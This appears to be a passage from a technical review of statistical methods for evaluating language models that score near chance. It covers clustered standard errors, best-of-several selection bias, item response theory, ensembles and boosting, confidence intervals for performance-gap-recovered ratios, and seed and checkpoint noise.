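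Miller also recommends adjusting the standard error when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, so its questions are not independent. Miller's method takes each question's deviation from the average result, adds up the deviations within each passage, and squares each passage's total. The standard error is found by summing these squares, taking the square root, and dividing by the number of questions. For an Anthropic model on DROP, this gave a standard error of 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the usual formula. The same procedure works for paired differences.

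Grouping can also make a score more stable than the usual formula implies. A model that ignores the direction of the comparison in QuaRTz tends to answer either the original question or its flipped version correctly, but not both. Its errors within each pair partly cancel, so treating the 784 questions as independent would overstate its standard error.

Miller also recommends reducing the randomness in the answers. A model that writes out its reasoning may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers can ask it repeatedly and average the results. In an example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps less and less, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of questions. Repetition doesn't help at all if the model's answer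 is the letter with the highest probability, since that is the same every time.

When a model answers with a single letter, Miller suggests scoring the probability it gives to the right letter instead of counting the answer as right or wrong. Near chance this makes the score far less noisy, since a model that gives each letter about 25% scores about 0.25 on every question. It also measures something different from accuracy, because a rise in the average probability from 25.0% to 25.3% could be clearly statistically significant even if no answer changed.

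Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, is not a good substitute. At a temperature of zero, a model always gets a question right if its probability of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong if that probability was below one half. Repeated answers to the same question no longer vary, but results differ more from question to question, and only adding questions can reduce that noise.

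These methods are all standard in other sciences. Language-model researchers have adopted them unevenly, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review.

### The best of several rounds

All the calculations so far assume that the researcher picked the two models before seeing their scores. Often, though, one of them was picked as the highest scorer among several candidates, such as five boosting rounds, ten prompts or twenty random seeds. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck, so it tends to overstate the model's true accuracy.

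If k scores have the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest lies above the true value by a predictable amount on average:

| Number of scores | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

On average, the best of five models that guess independently at random scores 26.5% on ARC-Challenge, 28.6% on GPQA Diamond and 30% on college mathematics.

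Successive rounds of one procedure are rarely independent, and the noise they share does not affect which one scores highest. If any two rounds differ on a share d of the n questions, the noise that belongs to each round alone has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)). With d at 0.2, that is 0.92 points on ARC-Challenge, and the best of five equally good rounds will beat the first by 1.1 points on average. On GPQA Diamond, the expected lead is 2.6 points. Many reported gains near chance are about this size, so a table that shows improvement from the first round to the best needs a comparison that accounts for picking the best of several rounds.

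Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose one for researchers who try many prompts and report the best. Instead of comparing the winner with the expected score of one random guesser, they compare it with the expected best of as many guessers as there were prompts. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right. All t guessers get at most j right with probability F(j)ᵗ, and the best gets exactly j right with probability F(j)ᵗ − F(j − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying each possible score by its probability gives the stronger baseline:

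expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ j × [F(j)ᵗ − F(j − 1)ᵗ], summed over j from 0 to n

On a two-option test with 100 questions, the baseline rises from 50% to 57.5% after ten tries. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 tries to reach 57.5%.

They tested this on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions and six models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to make the tasks harder. Most experiments compared 200 prompts that differed in their solved examples. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the expected best of the random guessers. For uncompressed models, the share was 16%.

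The same reasoning gives a p-value. If the winner got x questions right, the chance that the best of t guessers would do at least as well is 1 − F(x − 1)ᵗ. For one model, a score of 319 on ARC-Challenge (27.2%) is just distinguishable from chance, since a guesser scores that high only 4.4% of the time. But the best of five guessers scores that high about 20% of the time, so the winner of five rounds would need about 28.1% to be distinguishable from chance.

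Yauney and Mimno's calculation assumes independent guessers. Prompts or rounds that produce similar answers have fewer chances to score well by luck, so the baseline is stricter than necessary for them. Beating the baseline shows that the winner is better than guessing, but not that it is better than the first round.

Readers can apply these corrections only if they know how many attempts there were. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers from 2023 on prompting with solved examples. Three stated that their results were for the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the test questions were used.

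### Correcting for the search, or avoiding it

Comparing each of four later rounds with the first takes four tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be up to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) does this for three McNemar tests comparing methods of detecting distorted thinking in text. The threshold becomes 0.0167, and only one difference passes, with a p-value of 0.0046. Holm's method, which *IRTIQA* (2026) applies to groups of three comparisons, is never stricter than Bonferroni and sometimes more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

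Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the six-question limit. With four comparisons, the significance threshold is 0.0125. Seven wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.0156, which is above that threshold, so the best round needs a net gain of at least eight questions.

Bonferroni's method doesn't account for the similarity between rounds, so it is often too strict. Shuffling is more precise. For each question, a program randomly reassigns the five right or wrong results among the rounds. It then finds the best round's lead over the first, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a lead at least as large as the real one. Because each question keeps its own results, questions that are easy or hard for every round remain so in the shuffled data. Kübler and colleagues use a related simulation when they suspect that compression has damaged a model on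 just one of several benchmarks. They toss a coin for every discordant question, record the worst apparent loss on any benchmark, and check how often it is at least as bad as the real one.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using separate validation questions to choose the round, then scoring only that round on the test. Luck on the validation questions does not carry over to the test questions, so the choice does not bias the test score upward. ARC-Challenge has 1,418 questions outside its test portion that could be used for validation. Fixing the round in advance, for example by always reporting the last one, also avoids the bias and needs no extra questions.

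The winner's validation score still includes the luck that helped it win. Yauney and Mimno split their questions repeatedly, using three quarters to choose the best prompt and the rest to test it. When the winner's validation score beat ordinary chance, its test score also did so 81% of the time, compared with 92% when the validation score beat the stronger baseline. But requiring the stronger baseline also excluded about a fifth of the winners that went on to score above chance. Noisy validation data will also often lead to choosing a round that isn't the best, even though the test score is an unbiased measure of that round.

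### When to test the trend instead

A method that is supposed to improve with every round should be judged by a test for an upward trend, not by its best round. This is a single test that uses all the rounds, so it needs no correction for picking a winner. With five rounds, a researcher can give them weights of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then add up, for each test question, the weights of the rounds that got it right. A question that only the last two rounds answer correctly gets 3, and one that all five get right gets 0. The average of these totals, divided by 10, is the estimated gain in accuracy per round. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of questions, then divided by 10. Because the totals are computed question by question, the comparison is paired.

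The benefit of testing the trend grows with the number of rounds. If the gains are steady and the noise in each round is independent, testing the trend over five rounds is as precise as comparing the first round with the last using about 25% more questions. Over 20 checkpoints, it is as precise as that comparison using 3.7 times as many questions. If most of the gain comes in the second round and the scores then level off, comparing the first round with the average of the others is better. If the scores rise and then fall, as can happen when later rounds fit the mistakes in their training data, a trend test may miss a real improvement that would show up on validation questions. The researcher has to choose between these tests before seeing the scores.

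Averaging over neighboring checkpoints can also help when comparing two training methods. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, scoring them on 500 software-repair tasks. With one checkpoint from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

A smooth rise in accuracy across rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because every point comes from the same questions. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat their own answers whenever they take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would show the same gap every time, but a new set of questions could easily reverse it. The standard error from the question totals accounts for this variation between question sets, but not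 for run-to-run noise. That noise is a particular problem for boosting, where each round's ensemble usually contains the models from earlier rounds. One lucky model in round two can raise every later score and look like a trend, and only repeating the whole sequence with new seeds would reveal it.

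## How difficulty limits the gain a test can show

The same improvement in a model can add many points to its score on one test and almost none on another, because the size of the gain depends on how hard the questions are. The calculations so far assumed a gain of a given size and worked out how many questions it takes to detect it. On a test where every model scores near chance, most of the questions reveal little about which model is better.

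### How much an answer near chance reveals

Item response theory, which exams such as the GRE use for scoring, places test-takers and questions on a single scale. Each test-taker has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b. In the three-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter c is the guessing rate, which is 0.25 if all four options look equally good to someone who knows nothing. P approaches c when ability is far below difficulty and approaches 1 when ability is far above it. When ability equals difficulty, P is halfway between c and 1, which is 0.625 when c is 0.25. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises around that point.

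Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down θ. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of one answer, P(1 − P). For this model it equals

information = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

The last bracket is the chance-corrected score. A test's total information is the sum of the information from its questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that total. At 62.5% accuracy a question provides 0.15a² of information, and at 27% it provides 0.0019a², or about 1/78 as much. A test of questions this hard would therefore need about 78 times as many to measure ability equally precisely.

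| Probability of a correct answer | Questions needed to match one at 62.5% |
|---|---|
| 26% | 296 |
| 27% | 78 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 35% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 62.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 15 |

Very easy questions also provide little information. A question that a model gets right 99.8% of the time provides about as little as one it gets right 27% of the time. Questions are most informative when the model gets them right about 68% of the time, but anything from 50% to 80% is nearly as good.

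An improvement that raises a model's accuracy from 27% to 28% on the hard questions would raise it from 62.5% to 70.2% on questions better matched to its ability. If the old and new versions err independently, detecting the improvement with 80% power takes about 31,000 hard questions but only about 600 better-matched ones.

Guessing accounts for much of the loss. Without options to choose from, the model that scores 27% would get 2.7% of the same questions right, and each answer would carry 13.5 times as much information. Guessing multiplies the information by (P − c)/P, the fraction of the accuracy that is above chance. Adding options reduces the loss: with ten equally attractive options, the same model would score 12.4%, and each answer would carry 2.6 times as much information as with four.

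A model can also average 27% by having a 65% chance of answering correctly on 5% of ARC-Challenge's questions and guessing on the rest. All the information then comes from about 59 questions, which together carry four times as much as 1,172 questions at 27% each. Plain accuracy loses this advantage because the other 1,113 questions add only noise to the score.

The statistical model simplifies by assuming that one ability explains all the answers and that no test-taker does worse than guessing. The second assumption is false for questions that researchers selected because another model missed them.

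### Matching the questions to the model

If someone knows which questions suit a model, they can ask only those. Computerized adaptive tests do this for people. The program asks a question, updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability, picks the most informative question for that ability, and repeats. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same procedure for safety tests.

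Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU, from the published answers of 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, comparing adaptive selection with random sets of the same size. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls between checkpoints and divided the sum by the overall change from first to last. With ten questions per benchmark, this figure was 29.0 for random sets and 10.7 for adaptive ones. With 500 questions, it was 10.2 for random sets and 4.9 for adaptive ones. On MMLU, adaptive scores were steadier than random ones from fifty times as many questions, and they better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark.

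The steadiness comes mainly from choosing the questions. When Hofmann and colleagues kept the questions random and only replaced accuracy with estimated ability, rank predictions improved, but at 500 questions the noise was slightly higher than for plain accuracy. On HellaSwag, a test of picking a sensible continuation for a text, the program gave one 7-billion-parameter model very easy questions early in training and harder ones later. It needed about 20 questions to reach a fixed precision at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

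The method is weak for scores near chance because Hofmann and colleagues used a two-parameter model, which leaves out the guessing parameter c and so assumes that a model with very low ability gets everything wrong. By its formula, a question with a 27% chance of a correct answer carries 79% as much information as the best possible question with the same discrimination. With guessing included, it carries about 1%. The estimated discriminations probably correct part of this error, because a question that weak models get right only by luck doesn't separate them well and so receives a low a, but a lucky guess still counts as evidence of ability. The difficulty estimates also need updating as models improve, because all questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty.

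Adaptive testing also gives different models different questions, which loses much of the benefit of a paired comparison. To compare two models, researchers can instead choose one fixed set of questions that suits both. They should choose it using other models' answers, because selecting questions by a tested model's mistakes shifts that model's floor.

### What a vote can add

Ensembles are a common way to try to raise a weak supervisor's accuracy above chance. Suppose five models each have a 27% chance of picking the right option on every question and a 24.3% chance of picking each of the three wrong ones, and that they err independently. The ensemble picks the option with the most votes and breaks ties at random.

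The right option always wins with three or more votes. With two votes, it depends on the other three. The right option wins if they go to three different options, ties if they split two to one, and loses if they all agree. With one vote or none it always loses. If p is the chance of picking the right option and q the chance of picking any particular wrong one, the vote is correct with probability

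p⁵ + 15p⁴q + 90p³q² + 150p²q³

Suppose five independent models each choose the correct answer with probability p = 0.27 and each of the three wrong answers with probability q = 0.2433. Their vote is correct 28.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% for three such models. When each model's edge over chance is small, voting multiplies it by about 1.25 with three voters and 1.64 with five. The five-model ensemble therefore gains 1.3 points over one of its members, and detecting this gain with 80% power would take about 12,000 questions.

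Independence is a strong assumption. If five models all know the same 2.7% of the answers and guess on the rest, voting doesn't improve their accuracy, because they already agree on the answers they know and a vote among guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. To reach 28.3%, they would have to know different answers. Together they would then know about 13% of the answers, but the vote would get only about half of these right, because a model that knows the answer can be outvoted by four that guess.

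Averaging the models' probabilities could do much better in this case. If the informed model is almost certain and the others give each option about 25%, the average always favors the right option, and the ensemble scores 34.5%. But this requires models to be confident when informed and unsure otherwise, because a confidently wrong model can tip the average toward a wrong option just as easily.

Models that start from the same network and learn from the same data usually share many errors. If five models give identical answers on half of the questions and are independent on the other half, their vote reaches 27.7% accuracy. If the models favor the same wrong option on a question, voting makes that option more likely to be chosen than with a single model.

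Real models can be far from independent, as one of the ensemble tests by Agrawal and colleagues shows. They combined the probabilities of five models with equal weights and compared the result with a single model, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 on three datasets, each split in two ways. The ensemble scored higher in six of the twelve comparisons, by at most 1.0 point, and lower in the other six, by up to 5.4 points. On ARC, a single 3-billion-parameter model got 54.0% and the ensemble 52.8%, whereas a vote among five independent models with 54% accuracy would reach about 73%. Shared errors probably explain only part of this shortfall, because some of the later models may also have been worse than the first.

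### How luck decides a model's vote in boosting

Boosting gives more accurate models more influence. AdaBoost, the standard algorithm, handles two classes, and its multi-class extension SAMME weights each model by

α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(K − 1)

where ε is the model's error rate on the weighted training examples, K is the number of classes and the logarithms are natural. As *FeDABoost* (2025) points out, α is positive only if the model's accuracy exceeds 1/K. On a four-option test, a model with 25% accuracy gets a weight of zero.

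At 27% accuracy, the model's voting weight α is 0.10. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(n × ε × (1 − ε)), which is also 0.10 for 500 equally weighted examples. A measured accuracy about one standard error lower, at 25%, reduces α to zero, and one about a standard error higher, at 29%, doubles it. A model whose true accuracy is 27% will have a measured accuracy at or below chance about one time in six, and a model that only guesses will get a positive weight almost half the time. Unequal example weights make the estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted examples then account for more of the total.

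These errors matter because the ensemble picks the answer with the most total weight. If three models have weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the ensemble always gives the first model's answer, even when the other two agree on a different one. That model's larger weight may be due to luck.

The other half of boosting, giving more weight to missed examples, is also weak near chance. SAMME multiplies the weight of each missed example by exp(α), which is only 1.11 at 27% accuracy. The second model therefore trains on almost the same mixture of examples as the first, so there is little reason to expect it to learn something different.

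Boosting may fail on four-option questions even with perfectly measured weights. With two classes, boosting can drive the training error to zero if it can find a model slightly better than chance for every weighting of the examples. Mukherjee and Schapire (2011) proved in *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* that beating random guessing is not enough with more than two classes, and that SAMME's condition is therefore too weak.

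Suppose every available model rules out the same two wrong options on each four-option question, but picks the right answer over the remaining wrong one only 40% of the time. Suppose also that 40% of the models are right on each question. Then some model has at least 40% accuracy however the questions are weighted, well above the 25% expected by chance. But across all the questions, the wrong options receive more votes than the right ones under any weighting of the models, so no weighted vote can get every question right, and an equal vote gets them all wrong.

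*Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost* (Cho and Libgober, 2021) requires models to beat chance on every subset of at least two labels. The models in this example fail this stronger condition because they score 40% when only two options remain, where chance is 50%. If the condition holds, the training error of the paper's algorithm shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The condition is hard to verify for models near chance because each subset provides even less data than the full test.

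An uneven answer key can also distort SAMME's weights. *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020) notes that always guessing the most common class then beats 1/K. If B is the correct answer to 30% of the questions, a model that always picks B gets a weight of 0.25, more than twice the weight of a model with 27% accuracy on a balanced test. The paper proposes boosting on a chance-corrected measure instead of accuracy.

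Agrawal and colleagues boost individual tokens instead of whole answers, so the number of classes, K, is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, log(K − 1) is 10.8, so models with token accuracies of 20% and 30% get weights of 9.4 and 10.0, and accuracy hardly affects the vote. They therefore replace log(K − 1) with log(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)), where ε_pre is the error rate of the model before training. A newly trained model then gets a positive weight if it predicts answer tokens better than the untrained one did. This condition is easier to measure because there are many more tokens than questions, but a model can meet it by learning common answer words without getting better at choosing between the options.

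### Recovered gaps as noisy ratios

The PGR divides the student's gain over the supervisor by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so when that gap is small, modest errors in any of the three accuracies change the PGR a lot. For example, Agrawal and colleagues report an average ARC accuracy of 25.3% for Pythia-70M as supervisor and 28.6% for Pythia-410M as ceiling, a gap of 3.3 points. A student halfway between them would have a PGR of 0.50. If the student scored one point higher by luck, its PGR would be 0.80. If instead the supervisor scored one point higher by luck, the PGR would fall to 0.28, because both the gain and the gap would shrink.

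Difficulty alone can produce such a gap. If a supervisor and a ceiling model are two units of ability apart on the item response scale, with a = 1, they score 45% and 80% on questions midway between them in difficulty, but 25.5% and 28.6% on questions four units harder. The PGR also changes, even without noise. A student whose ability is exactly halfway between theirs has a PGR of 0.50 on the midway questions, 0.28 on the harder ones and 0.72 on questions four units easier than the midway ones. A difference in PGR between two benchmarks therefore need not mean that a training method worked better on one of them.

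Comparing two methods on the same test avoids this problem, but the number of questions needed still depends on the gap. If both students have the same supervisor and ceiling, a PGR difference of 0.1 is a tenth of the gap. With a 30-point gap, that is 3 points of accuracy, and the sample-size formula gives about 1,700 questions when exactly one of the students is right on 20% of them (d = 0.2). With a 3.3-point gap and the same d, the difference is 0.33 points and the formula gives about 144,000 questions, ten times as many as MMLU has.

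Two PGRs are comparable only if they use the same supervisor score as the baseline. Suppose a single supervisor scores 60%, its student 70% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.50. An ensemble raises the supervisor's score to 64% and the student's to 71%. The PGR falls to 0.44 if the ensemble's score becomes the baseline, even though the student improved. It rises to 0.55 if the baseline stays at 60%.

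### Error bars for a ratio

A PGR needs its own error bars, and the usual formulas fail when the gap is small. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, recommends Fieller's 1940 method, which checks every possible value ρ of the ratio. If ρ is the true PGR, the student's gain minus ρ times the gap should be zero apart from random error. The confidence set contains every ρ for which this difference is not statistically significant.

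Anyone with the three models' answers can do this with per-question scores, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For each question, they subtract (1 − ρ) times the supervisor's score and ρ times the ceiling's score from the student's score, then test whether the average result over all questions is significantly different from zero.

Suppose a student is halfway across a 3.3-point gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, on a test with ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions. If each pair of models disagrees on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval for the PGR runs from −0.57 to 1.57, so the student might be worse than its supervisor or better than the ceiling. If the gap were 30 points and the student still halfway across, the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.59, assuming that the student disagrees with each of the other two models on 30% of the questions and that the supervisor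 and ceiling disagree with each other on 40%.

If the models in the small-gap case disagree on 37.5% of the questions, as independent models near chance would, the gap is no longer significantly different from zero. Fieller's method then gives a confidence set for the ratio that includes every number. In other cases it gives two separate ranges, such as everything below −3 and everything above 0.2. Both results make sense because the true gap could be zero, so the ratio could be arbitrarily large in either direction. *Ratios* and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) both cite proofs that if a method always gives finite limits, its intervals can contain the true ratio far less often than they should.

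The delta method, a common shortcut that treats the ratio as approximately linear, always gives finite limits. According to Franz, it works well if the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value. For a 3.3-point gap, meeting that condition takes about 1,700 questions when the supervisor and ceiling disagree on 20% of them and about 3,100 when they disagree on 37.5%. Even then, the interval can be too wide to be useful. Franz also warns against treating the denominator as exact, because doing so leaves out part of the error and often makes error bars too short.

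Averaging PGRs over several training runs is risky for a similar reason. Suppose the student gains 2 points in each of three runs, while the measured gaps are 5, 4 and 0.5 points. The three PGRs are 0.4, 0.5 and 4, which average 1.63. Dividing the average gain by the average gap gives 0.63, which is much less sensitive to the 0.5-point gap. Discarding runs whose gap isn't significant selects runs in which the gap happened to look large, so the remaining error bars no longer have their stated coverage.

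### Choosing a test for weak-to-strong training

A usable test therefore needs a wide gap between supervisor and ceiling as well as enough questions. With d = 0.2 between the two students, the gap has to be at least this large for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in PGR:

| Test | Questions | Gap needed for a difference of 0.1 | Gap needed for a difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU college mathematics | 100 | 125 points | 63 points |
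| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 89 | 44 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 76 | 38 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 378 | 64 | 32 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 45 | 22 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 37 | 18 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 11 | 5 |

On a four-option test, a perfect score is 75 points above chance. At this level of disagreement, the three smallest tests would need a gap of more than 75 points between supervisor and ceiling to detect a difference of 0.1, so they cannot detect it whichever models researchers choose. ARC-Challenge can, but only if the supervisor and ceiling are as far apart as 35% and 72%. These figures leave out run-to-run noise, so experiments that compare training methods need a larger margin.

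A small pilot experiment can estimate the gap before anyone trains a student. The supervisor should score clearly above chance, and the ceiling should be well above the supervisor but not so close to 100% that only a few questions separate good students from better ones. The supervisor's accuracy is only a rough guide to how well it teaches, since two supervisors with the same score can produce students of different quality.

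If the pilot finds a gap of only a few points near chance, using easier questions will usually help more than adding more questions. On ARC's easier questions, for example, most of the 2018 systems were already close to the accuracy at which a four-option answer is most informative. Converting the test to two options, as the OpenAI researchers did for their language tasks, makes answers to hard questions less informative. A model that scores 27% with four options would score about 51% with two, and each answer would carry only about a third as much information.

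## How much scores move when nothing real has changed

The gap sizes calculated above don't include run-to-run noise because no simple formula gives its size. Researchers have to measure it by repeating the same procedure and recording how much the score changes.

### Noise from the answers and noise from the questions

Wang splits the variance of a score into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question, so it is one form of run-to-run noise. Data noise is Wang's name for question-sampling noise.

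A model that answers one question many times gets it right with some probability. The data variance is the variance of these probabilities across questions. The prediction variance is the variance of repeated answers to one question, averaged over all questions. By the law of total variance, the two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Two models with no knowledge can have the same total variance, with all of it prediction variance for one and data variance for the other. The first model picks a random letter each time it answers a question. Its probability of being right is 25% on every question, so its data variance is zero and its prediction variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The second always gives the same letter to the same question, so its prediction variance is zero and its data variance is 0.1875. On ARC-Challenge, both scores have a standard error of 1.3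 points. Asking every question ten times and averaging the results reduces the first model's standard error to 0.4 points but leaves the second model's at 1.3.

Wang's all-pairs method applies this split to the paired difference between every two models on a test. Comparing each model with one fixed reference would take less work but can mislead, because two models may both differ greatly from the reference but hardly at all from each other.

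On most tests, the paired prediction noise was larger than the paired data noise. Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, and the data part of the standard error on that test was typically less than half the prediction part. If it were exactly half, asking each question ten times would nearly halve the standard error of a comparison, and no number of repetitions could reduce it by more than 55%. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower the difference needed for significance from 12 points to between 2 and 4.

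These savings depend on how much the answers vary. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. Repeating the question doesn't help when scores are based on the letter with the highest probability, so the remaining options are to add questions or to average over several checkpoints or training runs.

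Averaging over repeated answers can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, one with a 60% chance of being right on each question and the other with a 61% chance. Enough repeated answers will show that the second is better, yet both would score 100% if they gave their most frequent answer to each question.

Wang found that models near chance are an exception to the rule of thumb that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. The rule fits models that get most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because two such models tend to agree. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of being right on every question. Wang reports that on MMLU, the noise between models near chance is closer to that of independent guesses, which raises the standard error of a difference from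 about 0.37 points to 0.52.

### Ten copies of the same model

Wang's measurements come from finished models, so they cannot show how much a score would change if someone trained the model again. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints per model and scored them on 13 tests, including MMLU in two formats. In the standard format the model picks a letter, and in the "cloze" format it picks the option whose text it gives the highest probability.

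The table gives the average final score, the standard deviation between seeds (averaged over the checkpoints), and the standard error from question sampling, which is the reported 95% margin divided by 1.96. The last column is the rank correlation between score and training time, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint and 0 if there is no trend.

| Test | Chance | Mean score | Deviation between seeds | Question-sampling error | Steadiness |
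|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 20 | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, letters | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, cloze | 25 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| COPA (100 questions) | 50 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.56 |

On most tests, scores differ between seeds by about half the question-sampling error. The law of total variance explains why. A question that every seed gets right, or every seed gets wrong, adds nothing to the variation between seeds. When models guess, every question adds to that variation, so scores should differ between seeds by the full question-sampling error.

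On MMLU with letters, scores differ between seeds by 0.57 points, more than the 0.37 expected from independent guesses on each question. Different seeds may favor different letters, and an uneven answer key would then raise some scores and lower others. Some seeds may also have begun to learn the format before others. The published averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The noise between runs is large compared with the gains researchers report near chance. If scores vary normally across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points on MMLU, two runs of an identical recipe will differ by more than one point about a fifth of the time on MMLU and more than a third of the time on ARC-Challenge.

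The steadiness figures show that a near-chance score reveals little about progress. The models were clearly improving, since their cloze scores on the same MMLU questions rose almost without interruption, but their letter scores had practically no trend. Scoring probabilities instead of right and wrong letters raised steadiness only from 0.09 to 0.15.

Madaan and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. MMLU with letters has a slightly higher ratio (52) than ARC-Challenge (46) only because the mean includes the 25 points that guessing provides. Subtracting those points first gives ratios of about 1.8 for MMLU with letters, 17 for ARC-Challenge and 104 for MMLU cloze.

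Madaan and colleagues had less success with methods from human testing. When they replaced whole tests with fixed sets of 100 questions that other researchers had chosen using item response theory, the deviation between seeds rose from 0.80 to 1.80 points on ARC-Challenge and from 0.21 to 2.06 on HellaSwag. Hofmann and colleagues got better results, but they compared adaptive tests with random sets of the same size rather than with the whole test, so the two findings are compatible.

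The Pythia models in the weak-to-strong experiments are much smaller than 7 billion parameters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine more copies of each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. At every size, the models were no better than random on ARC-Challenge. They did beat chance on ARC's easier questions, where agreement between two copies' answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. If the models use all four options equally often, two copies choose the same option on about 62% of the questions. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training error.

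One seed can outscore another on a test without being better. Equally good models get different questions right, and on a finite test these differences do not cancel exactly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) showed that this alone can explain much of the variation between runs, although runs of one language model, BERT-Large, did differ in quality. Using 10,000 runs of a small image classifier per setting, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) estimated that the variance in true accuracy was at most a fifth of the variance in test scores. In the limiting case, where every model is guessing, the highest-scoring seed has no advantage on new questions.

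### From one checkpoint to the next

Few groups can afford to train a large model ten times, so *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores varied across the last checkpoints of a single run. Over the final 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, the highest and lowest ARC-Challenge scores differed by 1.7 points, or about 20 questions.

To check whether variation between final checkpoints could stand in for other kinds of noise, they trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between final checkpoints also tended to vary more between starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). These correlations support using checkpoints to rank tests by noisiness, but they do not establish that checkpoint noise and seed noise are equally large.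 A deviation of half a point between checkpoints therefore cannot simply be used as the deviation between seeds.

Results can look very stable when the checkpoints being compared share almost all of their training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training, with three separate sets of data. The three resulting models scored 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3% on MMLU, and between 42.7% and 43.4% on ARC-Challenge. Three runs from scratch might have differed more.

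Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models, and noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints. They divided both by the mean score, which largely cancels in the signal-to-noise ratio. They then trained models on 25 different collections of text and checked whether the collections ranked in the same order by small models' scores as by those of 1-billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in how often the two model sizes gave the same order for a pair of collections. Signal or noise alone predicted this poorly.

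A ratio near 4 can arise without any signal, because the best and worst of 25 equally good models will differ by about 3.9 standard deviations on average if their errors are independent and normal. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio for accuracy was 9.8 on MMLU and 6.6 on ARC-Challenge, but only 2.5 on AGIEval.

They tested three ways to improve the ratio:

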